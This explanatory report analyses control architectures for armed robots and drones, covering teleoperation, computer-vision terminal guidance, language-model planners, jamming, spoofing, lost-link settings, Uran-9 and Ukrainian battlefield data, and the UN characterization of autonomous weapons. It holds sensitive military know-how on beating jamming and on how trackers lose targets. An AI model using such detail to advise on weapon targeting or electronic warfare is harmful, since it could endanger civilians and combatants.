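# Reliability and accountability of control architectures for autonomous armed robots

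## The parts of a control system for an armed robot

An armed robot is an uncrewed vehicle, aircraft or boat that carries a weapon. Some have a person at the controls throughout, while others do part of the work themselves. Weapons of the second kind predate modern artificial intelligence. The US Navy's Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that tracks and fires on incoming missiles with no operator input during the engagement, entered service in 1980. For decades such weapons mostly faced missiles and aircraft in places with few civilians. In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the legal scholar Aurel Sari (2026) argues that machine learning is changing this, and expects autonomous targeting to spread to more kinds of targets and places.

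A robot's control architecture is the arrangement of people, software and links that turns sensor data and orders into its actions. In teleoperation, a remote operator views the robot's sensor data and sends it commands. Computer vision is software that finds, classifies or follows objects in camera images. A language-model planner uses the kind of model behind chatbots to turn an instruction into a sequence of actions for other software to carry out. Most real systems combine these, and the combination affects how often the robot does what its users meant and whether anyone can be held accountable when it doesn't.

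### One decision, layer by layer

An armed robot might be a small tracked vehicle with a gun, parked beside a country road and ordered to destroy armoured vehicles between a bridge and a farm.

The bottom layer is sensing, which produces only numbers that have not yet been interpreted as objects such as tanks. The camera produces a grid of brightness values many times a second. A satellite navigation receiver calculates the vehicle's position from the arrival times of signals from several satellites.

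The perception layer turns sensor data into objects. Software draws a box around a patch of the image, attaches a label and a score, and follows the box from frame to frame. A score of 0.9 does not necessarily mean that nine in ten such objects are armoured vehicles, because the score's accuracy depends on how closely the road resembles the developers' training images. Someone also has to choose the minimum score that counts as a match. A lower threshold produces more false matches, while a higher one misses more real targets. The same layer estimates the robot's own position.

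Planning software picks the robot's next steps, such as driving to the bend, pointing the camera north, or requesting permission to fire. Older planners search through possible routes or follow fixed if-then rules. Some designs add a checker, separate from the planner, that blocks actions that break fixed rules, such as a ban on firing outside a marked area. Movement software then converts a step like "drive to the bend" into motor commands. Many times a second, it compares the robot's measured speed and heading with their target values and corrects the difference.

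The last part is weapon release. On the tracked vehicle, this is a separate step, and someone can still refuse it just beforehand. A one-way attack drone has almost no separate release step, because the aircraft is itself the munition and attacks by reaching its target.

Target selection, the decision to attack a particular object or person, has no layer of its own. Perception supplies the candidate, planning may rank it against others, and a person or a rule decides to attack. Much of the selection happens before the robot moves. In NATO's deliberate targeting process, as Sari describes it, political leaders approve the kinds of target, intelligence staff develop candidates, a review checks that each is lawful to attack, and the crew must positively identify the object just before engaging it. Sari expects autonomous weapons to take over only the last steps, chiefly matching an object against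 a stored profile, because they lack the computing power and intelligence available to a headquarters. Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that applies computer vision to video and satellite imagery, is used earlier in the process. It flags objects for human analysts and fires nothing, so Sari classes it as a decision-support system rather than a weapon.

### Who or what does the work

| Layer | Teleoperated vehicle | Drone with terminal guidance | Robot with a language-model planner |
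|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Cameras on board | Camera on board | Cameras and other sensors |
| Perception | Operator watching a screen | Operator first, then computer vision | Computer vision, often passing on its findings as text |
| Planning | Operator | Operator, until the drone locks on | Language model |
| Movement | Operator's commands, carried out by motor controllers | Guidance software on the final approach | Conventional control software |
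| Weapon release | Operator | Operator commits at lock-on; impact follows | A person, a fixed rule or the planner, depending on the design |

Terminal guidance, in the middle column, is automatic steering during the final approach to a target. It connects perception directly to movement. The software measures how far the target has moved from the centre of the image and steers to bring it back.

Each arrangement has a weakness that another can cover. A teleoperator can make sense of a scene that no developer foresaw, such as a farmer towing a wrecked tank, but needs a radio link good enough for live video. Link delay makes steering clumsy, and designers must decide in advance what the robot does if it loses contact with its operator, known as lost-link behaviour. Onboard computer vision needs no link but recognises only the kinds of object its developers prepared it for. A language model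 accepts orders in ordinary words and can rearrange a plan when something goes wrong, but it is far too slow to hold a drone steady in the wind. It also depends on perception, so if the vision software labels a tractor as an armoured vehicle, the language model plans for an armoured vehicle.

### Jamming and spoofing

Jamming overwhelms a radio or satellite navigation signal with noise so that the receiver loses it. Spoofing sends a false signal that the receiver accepts as real. An armed robot may depend on radio for both its control link and satellite navigation, and the damage depends on which one the enemy attacks.

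Jamming the control link cuts off the operator, so every function the operator performed stops at once. In a teleoperated vehicle, those functions are perception, planning and weapon release. The cameras and motors still work, but only the lost-link behaviour connects them. Onboard software keeps running, which is the main military argument for putting computer vision and terminal guidance on the vehicle. An onboard language model also keeps running, but the vehicle loses access to one on a distant server.

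Jamming satellite navigation disrupts sensing, a lower layer of the control system. The loss of signal is easy to notice, and the robot can fall back on inertial sensors, which estimate its position by adding up its accelerations and turns. But small errors accumulate, so the estimate drifts. Some robots instead compare camera images with a stored map.

A false signal may go unnoticed, because a spoofed receiver gives a position that is precise but wrong. The software that depends on that position then makes errors of its own. The planner sends the vehicle down the wrong road, and a checker that allows fire only inside a marked area can approve a shot well outside it if it uses the same false coordinates as the planner. An enemy could in principle spoof the control link too, but encryption and authentication make that much harder than jamming it.

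Neither attack changes what a camera records. An enemy counters computer vision with smoke, camouflage and decoys, which interfere directly with perception and require no radio.

### In, on and out of the loop

With a human in the loop, the system attacks only after a person approves that attack. With a human on the loop, it attacks by itself unless a supervising person stops it. With a human out of the loop, no person can approve or stop an attack after launch or activation.

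These phrases describe a robot at a given moment, and the tracked vehicle by the road can go through all of them in an afternoon without any change to its parts or code. At noon the link is good. The vehicle sends a picture of each candidate to its operator, who must press a key before it fires, so she is in the loop. At two o'clock she expects a column of tanks and switches the vehicle to fire ten seconds after each alert unless she cancels, which puts her on the loop. At three a jammer cuts the link. If the designers set the vehicle to stop firing when it loses contact, it holds fire until the link returns. If they set it to continue in its last mode, the human is out of the loop.

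The shift from a human "on the loop" to one "out of the loop" is easy to miss. A vehicle that needs approval will not fire if it receives no message. A vehicle that needs only the absence of a veto will fire, because it cannot tell whether the operator is content or sent an order to stop that never arrived. Designers can guard against this by requiring a steady signal from the operator's station and treating its absence as a veto, but then any jammer can stop the weapon from firing. Delay also reduces the time available for a veto. If pictures take a second to arrive and commands take a second to return, the operator has only eight seconds of a ten-second window.

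Loop language is much more common in public debate than in official rules. Before the United States revised its policy on autonomous weapons in 2023, the Washington think tank CSIS pointed out in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* that the policy had never included the phrase "human in the loop". The policy, Directive 3000.09, classifies weapons by how their targets are selected. A weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, even if a supervisor can override it (DefenseScoop, 2023). A robot with a human on the loop is therefore autonomous under the directive. A weapon intended to engage only targets that an operator has selected is semi-autonomous.

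The two vocabularies do not match. For example, if a homing missile is fired at one chosen ship, a person approved the attack, so a human was in the loop, yet there may be no way to call the missile back after launch. The Pentagon's category depends on who picked the ship, regardless of whether anyone can still call off the attack.

### Reliability and accountability

A robot is reliable if it does what its users intended, at a known rate, in stated conditions. The rate means little without the conditions, because a success rate measured on a clear test range in summer may not hold in snow or under jamming. Directive 3000.09 requires a weapon to have demonstrated its reliability "under realistic conditions", according to the Department of Defense summary.

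The layers' failure rates also compound. Suppose each of the five layers works 98 times in 100, and an attack goes as intended only if all five work. If their failures are independent, the whole chain works about 90 times in 100 (0.98⁵). Backups help, but how much they help also depends on independence. Two control links that each fail 10 times in 100 should both fail only once in 100 attempts if their failures are independent. If one jammer covers both, they fail together far more often, up to 10 times in 100. The calculation should also include people, since Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the directive's list of causes of failure includes human error and faulty interaction between people and machines.

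Accountability is a property of the institutions around the robot. It requires that someone had authority over the attack and knew enough to use it, that a record exists, and that an institution can impose consequences. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft that diplomats negotiated in Geneva, included most of these requirements in some form. It stated that responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines" and called for a responsible human chain of command and for ways to investigate and report incidents. Investigators have little evidence without a trace of what the software did. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) backed requirements in a later draft that autonomous weapons be traceable and explainable as well as predictable and reliable.

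A robot can be reliable without being accountable, and the reverse. A weapon that almost never errs but keeps no log and has no identifiable commander is reliable but unaccountable, while a crude teleoperated gun that often misses but has a named operator and a full video record is accountable but unreliable. Giving an operator an approval key does not guarantee both, because the operator may show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice despite evidence against it. An operator who approves every alert within a second has authority but little knowledge of what they are approving.

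### What counts as an autonomous weapon

States have no agreed legal definition of an autonomous weapon, but they now have a working description. On 4 September 2026, the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons, a forum under the UN-backed Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, adopted a report by consensus. Paragraph 25 of the report covers a combination of weapons and technological components that is "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", resulting in loss of life, without intervention by a human operator. The chair called this a "working characterization", according to a machine-made United Nations transcript. Türkiye stated for the record that it considers the paragraph descriptive and without prejudice to future understandings.

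Much of the disagreement has been about the verbs. Sari finds at least five senses of "identify" in the group's debates, from detection by a sensor to the legal judgement that an object is a lawful target. The May 2025 draft dropped the word, on the ground that selecting a target includes identifying it, and the December 2025 draft restored it. Because "and" joins the verbs, a weapon must do all of them to fall under the description, so a state that reads "identify" strictly can argue that its own weapon is not covered. Supporters of the shorter formula wanted to close that loophole. Other delegations worried that it would also cover the homing missiles they already own. The United Kingdom argued in 2018 that even Phalanx only detects targets by parameters its controller sets, and does not select them by its own reasoning.

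RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, reported in 2025 that the word "lethal" also drew objections from observers at the talks, because humanitarian law protects civilians from injury as well as death.

Another dispute concerns how specific an order must be for the human to have chosen the target. The Israeli Harpy circles over an area, compares radar emissions with a library of hostile signatures and attacks a match without further confirmation. Sari counts this as real target selection, which a missile fired at one known radar does not perform. The chair's recorded understanding is similar. A system falls outside the description if the attackers have themselves identified a particular formation for it to attack, but not if they give it a category within which it finds its own targets. The tracked vehicle would therefore fall outside the description if ordered to destroy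 the three tanks parked at the bridge, but inside it if ordered to destroy any armoured vehicle on the road.

The chair also recorded that the description depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers built it for. This is hard to reconcile with the bridge example, because a machine's capabilities stay the same from one mission to the next, while the choice of target depends on the mission.

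It is also unclear which components count as part of the weapon. Earlier drafts referred to "functionally integrated" components, which tied each part to the working of the weapon. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post on the law blog EJIL: Talk!, Sari notes that the final text requires only that the parts operate together. In a network, one sensor may find the target, a distant computer may confirm it and a third machine may fire, and these roles can change in the next attack. Read literally, the text could make equipment that is not a weapon part of one because it might supply data to it. That equipment might then need the legal review that Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires for new weapons, and Sari finds it unclear whether the states intended this.

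## Uran-9 in Syria, a combat vehicle driven by radio

The Uran-9 is a Russian armed robot that looks like a small tank. It weighs about 12 tonnes, runs on tracks, and carries a 30-millimetre cannon, a machine gun and anti-tank missiles. Nobody rides in it. Operators at a command post drive it and fire its weapons by radio, so it is almost purely teleoperated.

The Uran-9 was designed for reconnaissance and fire support, including in towns. The military analyst Bendett (2018), in *Russian Ground Battlefield Robots*, gives its intended range as up to three kilometres from the operator, or six for a team of vehicles. The vehicle has little purpose without that distance, because an operator a few streets behind it is still in the battle.

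### The Syrian trial

Russia tested the Uran-9 in Syria before April 2018. According to Defence Blog's *Syrian combat trials expose flaws in Russia’s unmanned mini-tank*, Andrei Anisimov, a senior officer at one of the Russian Defence Ministry's research institutes, presented the results at a conference held in St Petersburg from 3 to 6 April. Among low-rise buildings, operators could control the vehicle reliably at an average of only 300 to 500 metres, which is 10 to 17 per cent of the intended three kilometres. They lost control of it 17 times for up to a minute and twice for up to an hour and a half.

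The sensors and weapons also performed poorly. The vehicle could identify targets no more than two kilometres away, and one optical station produced false detections and failed to detect enemy sights. The guns and cameras were not stabilised, so the Uran-9 had to stop to shoot. btvtinfo (2019), a military vehicle blog that posted an English version of the fault list, adds eight faults in the missile launch circuits and two failures of the thermal sight. The cannon had six "delays" and one failure. Russian gunners also use their word for "delay" to mean a stoppage, so the delays may have been mechanical and unrelated to the radio.

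The figures are hard to turn into a failure rate because they come without the number of vehicles, missions or hours driven. Nineteen losses of control in a week would be far worse than nineteen in six months. Task & Purpose, an American military news site, noted at the time that it was unclear what "loss of control" meant. The term could cover a frozen picture, a vehicle that ignored its steering commands, or both. The counts also do not separate radio breaks caused by buildings from those caused by jamming.

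A leaked analysis by the British arms company BAE Systems seems to support Anisimov's report, but probably adds little to it. Overt Defense's *Russia’s Killer UGV “Not Able to Perform the Assigned Tasks”* (2019) described the analysis, which found "significant delays" after fire commands and little ability to act alone if the signal failed. BAE's verdict and its forecast that such robots needed another 10 to 15 years closely match Anisimov's, so the company may have been working from his report.

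An unnamed industry source gave a more favourable account, telling the defence publisher Jane's that the vehicle had shown "high performance" in Syria and that work was under way to increase its range, according to C4Defence's *Russia’s Uran-9 to be upgraded* (2018). Anisimov is more believable, since a ministry researcher had little to gain by inventing faults in a Russian weapon. The army accepted the Uran-9 into service in 2019 anyway. Kohanets, in *From Hype to Humiliation*, an October 2025 article for a Ukrainian state-backed outlet, found no verified combat use in Ukraine, so there is no battlefield record to show whether the upgrades worked.

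### What the link carries and what blocks it

A teleoperated vehicle must send its operator video and readings such as speed and where the gun is pointing, and receive steering, braking and firing commands. Romaniak and Levus, in *Adaptive software architecture for managing autonomous robotic logistics in contested environments*, simulated a conventional video stream at 8 megabits per second. Commands need only a tiny fraction of that capacity, but each one is useful only briefly. A weak link may therefore still carry a command to drive forward after the operator has lost a usable view of what is ahead.

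Radio frequencies with enough bandwidth for live video travel in nearly straight lines. Walls absorb and reflect them, and a ground vehicle's antenna stands only a few metres high, so one row of houses can obstruct the signal between the vehicle and its operator. An aircraft above the rooftops has a much clearer path. Lower frequencies bend around obstacles better but usually offer less bandwidth for video.

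Terrain also makes jamming easier, because less noise can drown out a signal that has already lost most of its strength passing through buildings. *Combat UGVs in Recent Operations* (Böhm, Nohel and Zahradníček, 2026), a review of ground robots in Syria, Gaza and Ukraine, cites field experiments in which jamming could cut the connection completely.

### The cost of delay

Even a working radio link delays control, because the camera has to capture and compress a picture, the radio has to send it, and the command has to travel back. If this takes half a second and the vehicle is driving at 5 metres a second (18 kilometres an hour), it covers 5 × 0.5 = 2.5 metres before a command takes effect. If the operator needs another half second to react, the vehicle travels 5 metres before the brakes engage, plus the braking distance. It would hit a child who stepped out 4 metres ahead before it began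 to slow down.

Longer links can add much more delay. Romaniak and Levus write that the delay on remote networks is often more than 1 to 10 seconds. At the same speed, a vehicle travels 5 metres in 1 second and 50 metres in 10. Operators can cope by driving slowly, or by moving a little and waiting for the picture to catch up, but a vehicle that keeps pausing is easier to hit.

Delay affects shooting as well. The operator aims at a picture that is always slightly out of date, and someone running across the street at 4 metres a second moves 2 metres in half a second. More seriously, if a civilian walks into the line of fire a quarter of a second before the gun fires, no operator on that link could see them in time to stop it, even though a person is in the loop for every shot.

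Software can reduce the load on the link. In their simulation, Romaniak and Levus had the robot send only the parts of the picture that mattered, such as obstacles and possible targets, which cut the video to 0.4 megabits per second. The robot also stored commands so it could keep moving smoothly through short breaks in the link. On a poor link, command delay fell from more than 2 seconds to 0.8 seconds. Under simulated electronic attack, the share of commands lost or out of date fell from 45 to 8 per cent. Romaniak and Levus acknowledge that the simulation did not reproduce how radio behaves on a battlefield, so the size of the gain in the field is uncertain.

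Romaniak and Levus designed these techniques for supply robots, and both need more care on an armed one. If software chooses which parts of the picture to send, a person it fails to recognise may never appear on the operator's screen. Storing a "stop" command is safe because carrying it out late does little harm. A "fire" command carried out late could hit whoever is standing there by then, so it should expire quickly.

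### When the link fails

Lost-link behaviour needs separate settings for movement and for the weapon, and every choice carries some risk.

| Setting | What it is for | Harm it risks |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Keeps the vehicle from driving blind | It becomes an easy target, blocks the road, or falls into enemy hands with its weapon |
| Return | Brings it back to where the link last worked | It may hit people who have moved onto the route, or get lost if satellite navigation is jammed too |
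| Continue | Finishes the task despite jamming | It carries out an order the operator may be trying to cancel |
| Disable the weapon | Prevents shots that nobody approved | It cannot protect itself or nearby troops, and a jammer can silence it |
| Keep the weapon active | Lets it go on fighting | It may shoot civilians, surrendering soldiers or its own side, with no way to call it off |

The Syrian figures show why a single response to lost radio contact is rarely enough. If the Uran-9 had turned for home at every break, it would have abandoned its task 17 times over interruptions of a minute or less. Stopping and waiting could have left it standing in the street for an hour and a half on two occasions. A staged rule handles both short and long breaks better. The vehicle disables its weapon at once, stops, and starts back only after several minutes without a signal. None of the published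 accounts of the trial describes what the Uran-9 did during its long breaks.

Disabling the weapon is cautious, but it does not protect against an enemy who breaks into the link instead of blocking it. Two Russian military authors warned, in an article that Army Recognition summarised in 2021, that an intruder could feed the robot false information or take control of it. They also warned that radiation and electromagnetic weapons can knock out a robot's electronics, and they considered this risk critical when there is no backup manual control of weapons and movement. The crew of an ordinary tank can still turn the gun by hand if the electronics fail.

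While the link works, accountability for a teleoperated weapon is fairly simple, since the operator is known and the control station can record the video. Once the link fails, the operator can no longer intervene, and responsibility for what happens next falls mainly on whoever chose the lost-link settings and on the commander who sent the vehicle there. A commander who knew that control became unreliable at 500 metres and sent an armed vehicle a kilometre into a town would find it hard to blame the radio failure for any harm that followed. Investigators would need a recorder on the vehicle itself, because the control station's recording ends when the video link fails.

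### Armed ground robots in Ukraine, 2025 and 2026

Ukraine has since used ground robots on a scale nobody attempted in Syria. Industry delivered 15,000 of them to frontline units in 2025, up from 2,000 the year before, according to the Modern War Institute at the US Military Academy. *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (Farrell, 2026) reports that Ukrainian robots completed 31,398 missions in October 2026, up from 7,511 in January.

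Very few of these missions involve shooting. In the 3rd Assault Brigade, which has its own ground-robot battalion, combat makes up only 2 per cent of robot tasks, according to *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026). Nearly all the rest are supply runs and evacuations. If that share held across the army, October's total would include roughly 630 combat missions, though this brigade may not be typical.

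Range has improved most. In March 2026 a Ukrainian robot drove about 12 kilometres each way near Pokrovsk to collect a wounded soldier. A drone hit the robot and it briefly lost its link, but the soldier survived. Bidochko reports that the journey took 12 hours, an average of 2 kilometres an hour. At that speed the robot moves less than 30 centimetres during a half-second delay, so a slow evacuation robot can tolerate a link that would be dangerous for a vehicle in a firefight.

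Armed robots often work much closer to their operators. *War's next tech leap* (Mukhina, 2026) describes a machine-gun robot that a soldier controls by tablet from a protected position, sometimes a dugout hundreds of metres away. About the same range counted as a failure for the Uran-9. It is more acceptable for this robot, which fires from a position near its own troops and is not expected to lead an assault through a town. Its gun is also stabilised, unlike the Uran-9's weapons.

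More ambitious attacks have had mixed results. In July 2026 an uncrewed boat landed a machine-gun robot with AI-assisted targeting on the Russian-held Kinburn Spit, where it engaged targets. It is unclear from Bidochko's account how much of the aiming the software did. Axe (2026) reported in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* that a few months later Ukraine sent 28 armed robots against Russian lines with no soldiers alongside, and that Russian drones defeated them.

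The mission totals do not give a failure rate. Farrell explains that units log each successful mission and earn points for buying equipment, so the count leaves out robots that broke down, lost their link or were destroyed on the way. Loss figures are no more reliable. Ukraine says it hit more than 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026, but its General Staff's separate tally for the whole war was only 3,213 on 23 November, according to Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*. Even with a reliable count of losses, calculating a loss rate would require the number of Russian missions.

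Ukraine has made individual robot failures affordable. Bidochko describes a soldier trapped near Russian positions for 33 days. Ukraine lost six robots trying to reach him, and the seventh brought him back. If each robot had only a one-in-seven chance, and the attempts were independent, seven tries would give about a 66 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − (6/7)⁷). A rescue service can therefore be fairly reliable even when its robots are not, if they are cheap enough to lose. This works because losing a supply robot harms nobody, except perhaps people who were already in danger. If an armed robot shoots the wrong person, sending another robot cannot undo the harm.

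Military practitioners seem to see the same limit. Böhm and colleagues rate the readiness of ground robots for direct fire support as only low to medium and call for more work on communications and resistance to jamming. They asked ten practitioners to name up to three roles with the most short-term promise. Nine chose logistics, two chose direct fire support, and none chose autonomous attack.

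## Attack drones in Ukraine under jamming

Ground robots do very little of Ukraine's shooting compared with flying drones. In November 2025 Ukrainian drones flew more than 304,000 missions, while ground robots completed nearly 2,000 tasks. The commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, said drones carried out around 60 per cent of all strikes on Russian frontline targets (Ukrainska Pravda, *Around 60% of frontline strikes carried out by drones*, 2025).

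Many of these aircraft are first-person-view drones, or FPVs, which have four propellers and a forward camera. The pilot watches the camera's picture through goggles. Jajcay (2025), who spent six months on a Ukrainian FPV team, writes in *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* that most are single-use, carry up to 1.5 kilograms of explosive and blow up on the target. A sortie costs about $500.

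First-person-view (FPV) attack drones now come in three versions. The first takes its commands by radio, and jamming can stop it at any point. The second takes them through a fibre-optic cable that unwinds behind it, which jamming does not affect. The third is also flown by radio but has computer vision that follows a target once the pilot has locked on, so jamming can stop it only before then.

### Radio control

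If a jammer drowns out the video from a radio-controlled first-person-view (FPV) drone or the commands from its pilot, the drone usually crashes. To save money, Ukraine's ordinary models carry no compass, satellite receiver or inertial navigation, so no onboard system can take over when the link is lost.

Russia uses portable jammers to protect valuable targets such as tanks within a radius of roughly 200 to 300 metres, and large stations to disrupt much wider areas, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025). Ukraine also loses drones to its own jammers and to crowded radio frequencies, since as many as a dozen teams may share a handful of them.

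Pilots often lose the video feed even when no jammer is nearby. The pilot may be 10 kilometres away, and hills and buildings block the signal as the drone descends. Jajcay says pilots work around this by climbing, pointing the drone at the target and hoping that momentum carries it there. The pilot may not see the impact.

Until the radio link fails, the pilot can call off an attack by steering the drone away. After that, nobody can, although a drone without guidance soon hits the ground. The video recording also stops then, so evidence of what happened may have to come from a second drone watching from above.

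Ukraine documents its successful drone strikes well. Defence Minister Mykhailo Fedorov said that drone video confirmed all 819,737 successful strikes in 2025, according to Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Drone Troops Claim Big Russian Kill Scores*. The head of the Unmanned Systems Forces, Ukraine's separate drone branch, says that a military intelligence system called Delta stores evidence for each mission, according to Censor.NET's *Over 100,000 invaders have been eliminated in past year* (2026). It is much harder to document what happens when a drone loses its video feed and comes down behind a hill, and there may be no video even if it lands on a house.

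### Fibre-optic cable

Russia began flying FPV drones on fibre-optic cable in the spring of 2024, and Ukraine soon followed. The cable carries both video and commands, so there is no radio signal to jam or detect, and hills interfere with the link much less. The pilot has clear video all the way to the ground and can turn away at the last moment, and the recording continues until impact. Some crews land the drone beside a road and wait hours for a vehicle, which gives the pilot far more time to look than a diving attack does.

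Control by cable is teleoperation over a link that jamming does not affect, and of the three versions it leaves the clearest evidence of who did what. The cable can snag on obstacles, and it tangles if the drone circles or doubles back, so several pilots whom Jajcay knew resisted using it. DroneXL (2026) reported in March that the cable regularly breaks on long flights. The crew then loses contact with the drone and cannot recover it, sometimes with a heavy payload still attached, which leaves live explosive where the drone came down. An engineer in one Ukrainian platoon built a version that switches to radio when the cable fails, for about $60 extra, but the drone can then be jammed.

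Supply has been as much of a problem as breakage. For *Inside Ukraine's Fiber-Optic Drone War*, Altman (2025) interviewed the drone commander of the Azov brigade, who said the price was about $1,200 for a range of 10 kilometres. Fewer than 5 per cent of his drones used cable, because good manufacturers had waiting lists of two to three months and he did not want products from bad ones. Eight months later, Ukrainska Pravda's *Drone shortages and severed links* (2026) reported that crews still complained of few reliable models and of quality that varied sharply between batches. A commander who wants a pilot in control until impact may therefore lack suitable drones.

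### Computer vision after a human choice

The pilot of a vision-assisted FPV drone flies it by radio for most of the flight, steering it to the area and finding a target, then hands over to software for terminal guidance. *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (Chivers, 2025), a New York Times Magazine article, describes a test of Underdog, an add-on module from the Ukrainian company NORDA Dynamics. The pilot placed a cursor over an SUV, which was shown magnified in the corner of the screen, and selected "pixel lock". He then lifted his hands from the controls, and the drone dived at the moving car.

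The Fourth Law, another Ukrainian company, sells such a module for $50 to $100, according to CSIS. One algorithm follows the target from frame to frame while another flies the aircraft, and a neural network continually updates the target's outline.

After lock-on, the drone no longer needs the radio link, so jamming can stop the attack only before that point. The Fourth Law's module handles the last 400 to 500 metres, according to Velhan's *AI gives Ukrainian FPV drones battlefield boost*, which cites an article in Le Monde. That is enough to cross a portable jammer's range, but it does not help against a large station that cuts the link several kilometres earlier. The head of a Ukrainian drone company had this problem in 2024, according to *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (Stepanenko, 2025), a report for the Institute for the Study of War. Russian jammers stood along the front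 line instead of beside the drones' targets, which made it hard to keep contact with a drone from launch. One widely used module partly solves this with a cruise mode that holds height, speed and heading until the drone leaves the jammed area.

While the video link works, the pilot can watch the dive and take back control. In the NORDA test he took back control twice, the first time when the drone had almost reached the windscreen. If the link fails, the pilot loses the video and the attack continues.

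In 2025, jammers stopped two ordinary drones sent to attack warehouses near the border village of Borysivka, where a Russian drone team seemed to be hiding. The third attempt used a Bumblebee, a vision-assisted drone from a venture led by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. The pilot and navigator compared the picture with a map, agreed on the building and locked the drone onto it. The drone lost contact as it descended, but kept going and exploded against an outside wall. Another drone filmed the impact, but nobody could tell whether the explosion had hurt any soldiers.

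A strike like that can leave a recording up to the moment the link failed, and perhaps an outside view of the explosion. Any data still on the drone is likely to be lost in the blast. The crew can therefore show which target they chose, because the link had to be working when they chose it, but they may have no record of what the software was following in the final seconds.

### How software loses a target

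A simple tracker stores the patch of the image that the pilot marked, searches each new frame for the most similar patch, and steers the drone towards it. It does not need to recognise the target as a tank. The target's image grows and turns as the drone approaches, so the software has to keep updating the stored patch.

When a truck drives behind a tree, nothing in the frame closely matches the stored patch. The software can assume the truck is still moving at its last speed and wait, but the truck may have turned. It can also accept the best available match, which may be the tree. Partial cover causes a slower failure. If the software refreshes the patch while branches hide half the truck, the stored patch becomes partly branches, and after a few more refreshes it may be mostly branches.

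Poor light reduces the contrast between the target and its surroundings, so more of the frame resembles the target. In a Ukrainian winter it is dark for 14 hours a day, and few FPVs have night vision. Distance also makes targets harder to distinguish because they cover fewer pixels. If a camera's image is 700 pixels wide and shows a strip of ground 1,000 metres wide from 500 metres away, each pixel covers about 1.4 metres. A 7-metre tank seen from the side is then five pixels long, and a standing soldier is less than one pixel wide. Magnifying lenses help, but they add cost.

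This may explain why the published ranges differ. CSIS, which interviewed military officials and manufacturers, gives an average recognition range of 1 kilometre in combat. Stepanenko quotes a manufacturer who had tested such drones for almost two years and said in May 2025 that FPV cameras could not recognise targets at 500 metres.

Trackers can also drift from the target to a similar object. If two trucks of the same colour cross paths, the software may follow the wrong one because it tells them apart only by appearance. Footage from January 2024 showed a Lancet-3, a Russian attack drone, lock on to an armoured vehicle and then swerve at the last minute into a pile of debris. The swerve is consistent with drift, though the video does not establish the cause.

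Newer software adds a recogniser trained on pictures of vehicles, so it can find a truck again after a tree has hidden it. A Ukrainian pilot told Reuters that if he marks a car from 2 or 3 kilometres away, the system adjusts to it (Pavlov and Hunder, 2025, *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming*). This corrects small errors in the pilot's aim when there is one car on the road, but when two cars are close together, it could also determine which one the drone attacks.

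Demonstrations rarely include these problems. Chivers points out that NORDA's test took place in daylight with a slow car and no power lines or other traffic. The soldiers and technicians he interviewed called such weapons brittle and less accurate than a skilled pilot. Another operator told Euromaidan Press that the targeting software was "still raw" and handled vehicles on rough ground badly.

### Hit rates and who counted them

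Nobody appears to have counted hits for all three versions under the same conditions. The best-known estimate for ordinary FPVs is that 60 to 80 per cent fail to reach their targets, according to *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War* (2025) by RUSI, a London defence think tank. Oleksii Babenko, head of the Ukrainian drone maker Vyriy, gave figures for cable drones around mid-2025 in Militarnyi's *Vyriy Founder Compares Accuracy of Ukrainian and Russian Fiber Optic Drones*.

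| Version | Success rate | Source of the number | Sample | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio | 43% of sorties, or 20–30% if requests the team declined also count | Jajcay, from his own team's flights, 2024–25 | Six months, number of sorties unstated | Right target hit, warhead exploded |
| Radio | 20–40%, implied by the failure rate | RUSI, February 2025 | Unstated | Target reached |
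| Radio | As low as 30% | Azov drone commander, in Altman, May 2025 | Unstated | Target reached |
| Radio | 10–15% for most missions, 30–50% for skilled pilots | Frontline operators, in CSIS, 2025 | Interviews | Mission succeeded |
| Cable | About 50% | Azov drone commander, in Altman, May 2025 | Unstated, fully working drones only | Target struck |
| Cable | Up to 50% at 10 km, 10–30% at 15 km | Babenko, in Militarnyi, mid-2025 | Unstated | Target reached |
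| Cable (Russian) | 80% at up to 20 km | Babenko, citing radio intercepts | Unstated | Target reached |
| Vision | 70–80%, up from 10–20% without it | Military and company interviewees, in CSIS, 2025 | Interviews | Target engaged |
| Vision | 10 of 10 | One unit's trial, in Velhan, November 2025 | 10 launches | Target hit |
| Vision | About half | Pilot in the Nemesis brigade, in Velhan, November 2025 | First 20 combat strikes | Strike succeeded |

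The success rates reported for radio-controlled drones agree fairly well, given how loosely most of the sources define success. Jajcay's figures are the most useful because he kept count and explained what he counted, but they may still overstate the success rate. Most of his team's sorties were against targets that a mortar or another drone had already hit, and an immobile truck at a known position is easy to find. A quarter of the team's drones also had faults that stopped them taking off, usually found during launch preparations, and these presumably weren't counted as sorties. However, his commanders sometimes insisted on flying into areas where the drones were almost certain to meet jamming, which probably lowered the rate.

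The cable figures also exclude some failures. The Azov commander's 50 per cent covers only working drones, although faulty drones were one of the main complaints. Babenko was criticising competitors' products, and in September 2025 his company and The Fourth Law announced mass production of a vision-assisted FPV. His 80 per cent for Russian drones is based on intercepted radio traffic, which includes only what people chose to discuss on the radio. Cable probably does beat radio at 10 kilometres under heavy jamming, but the figures are too rough to support any other ranking.

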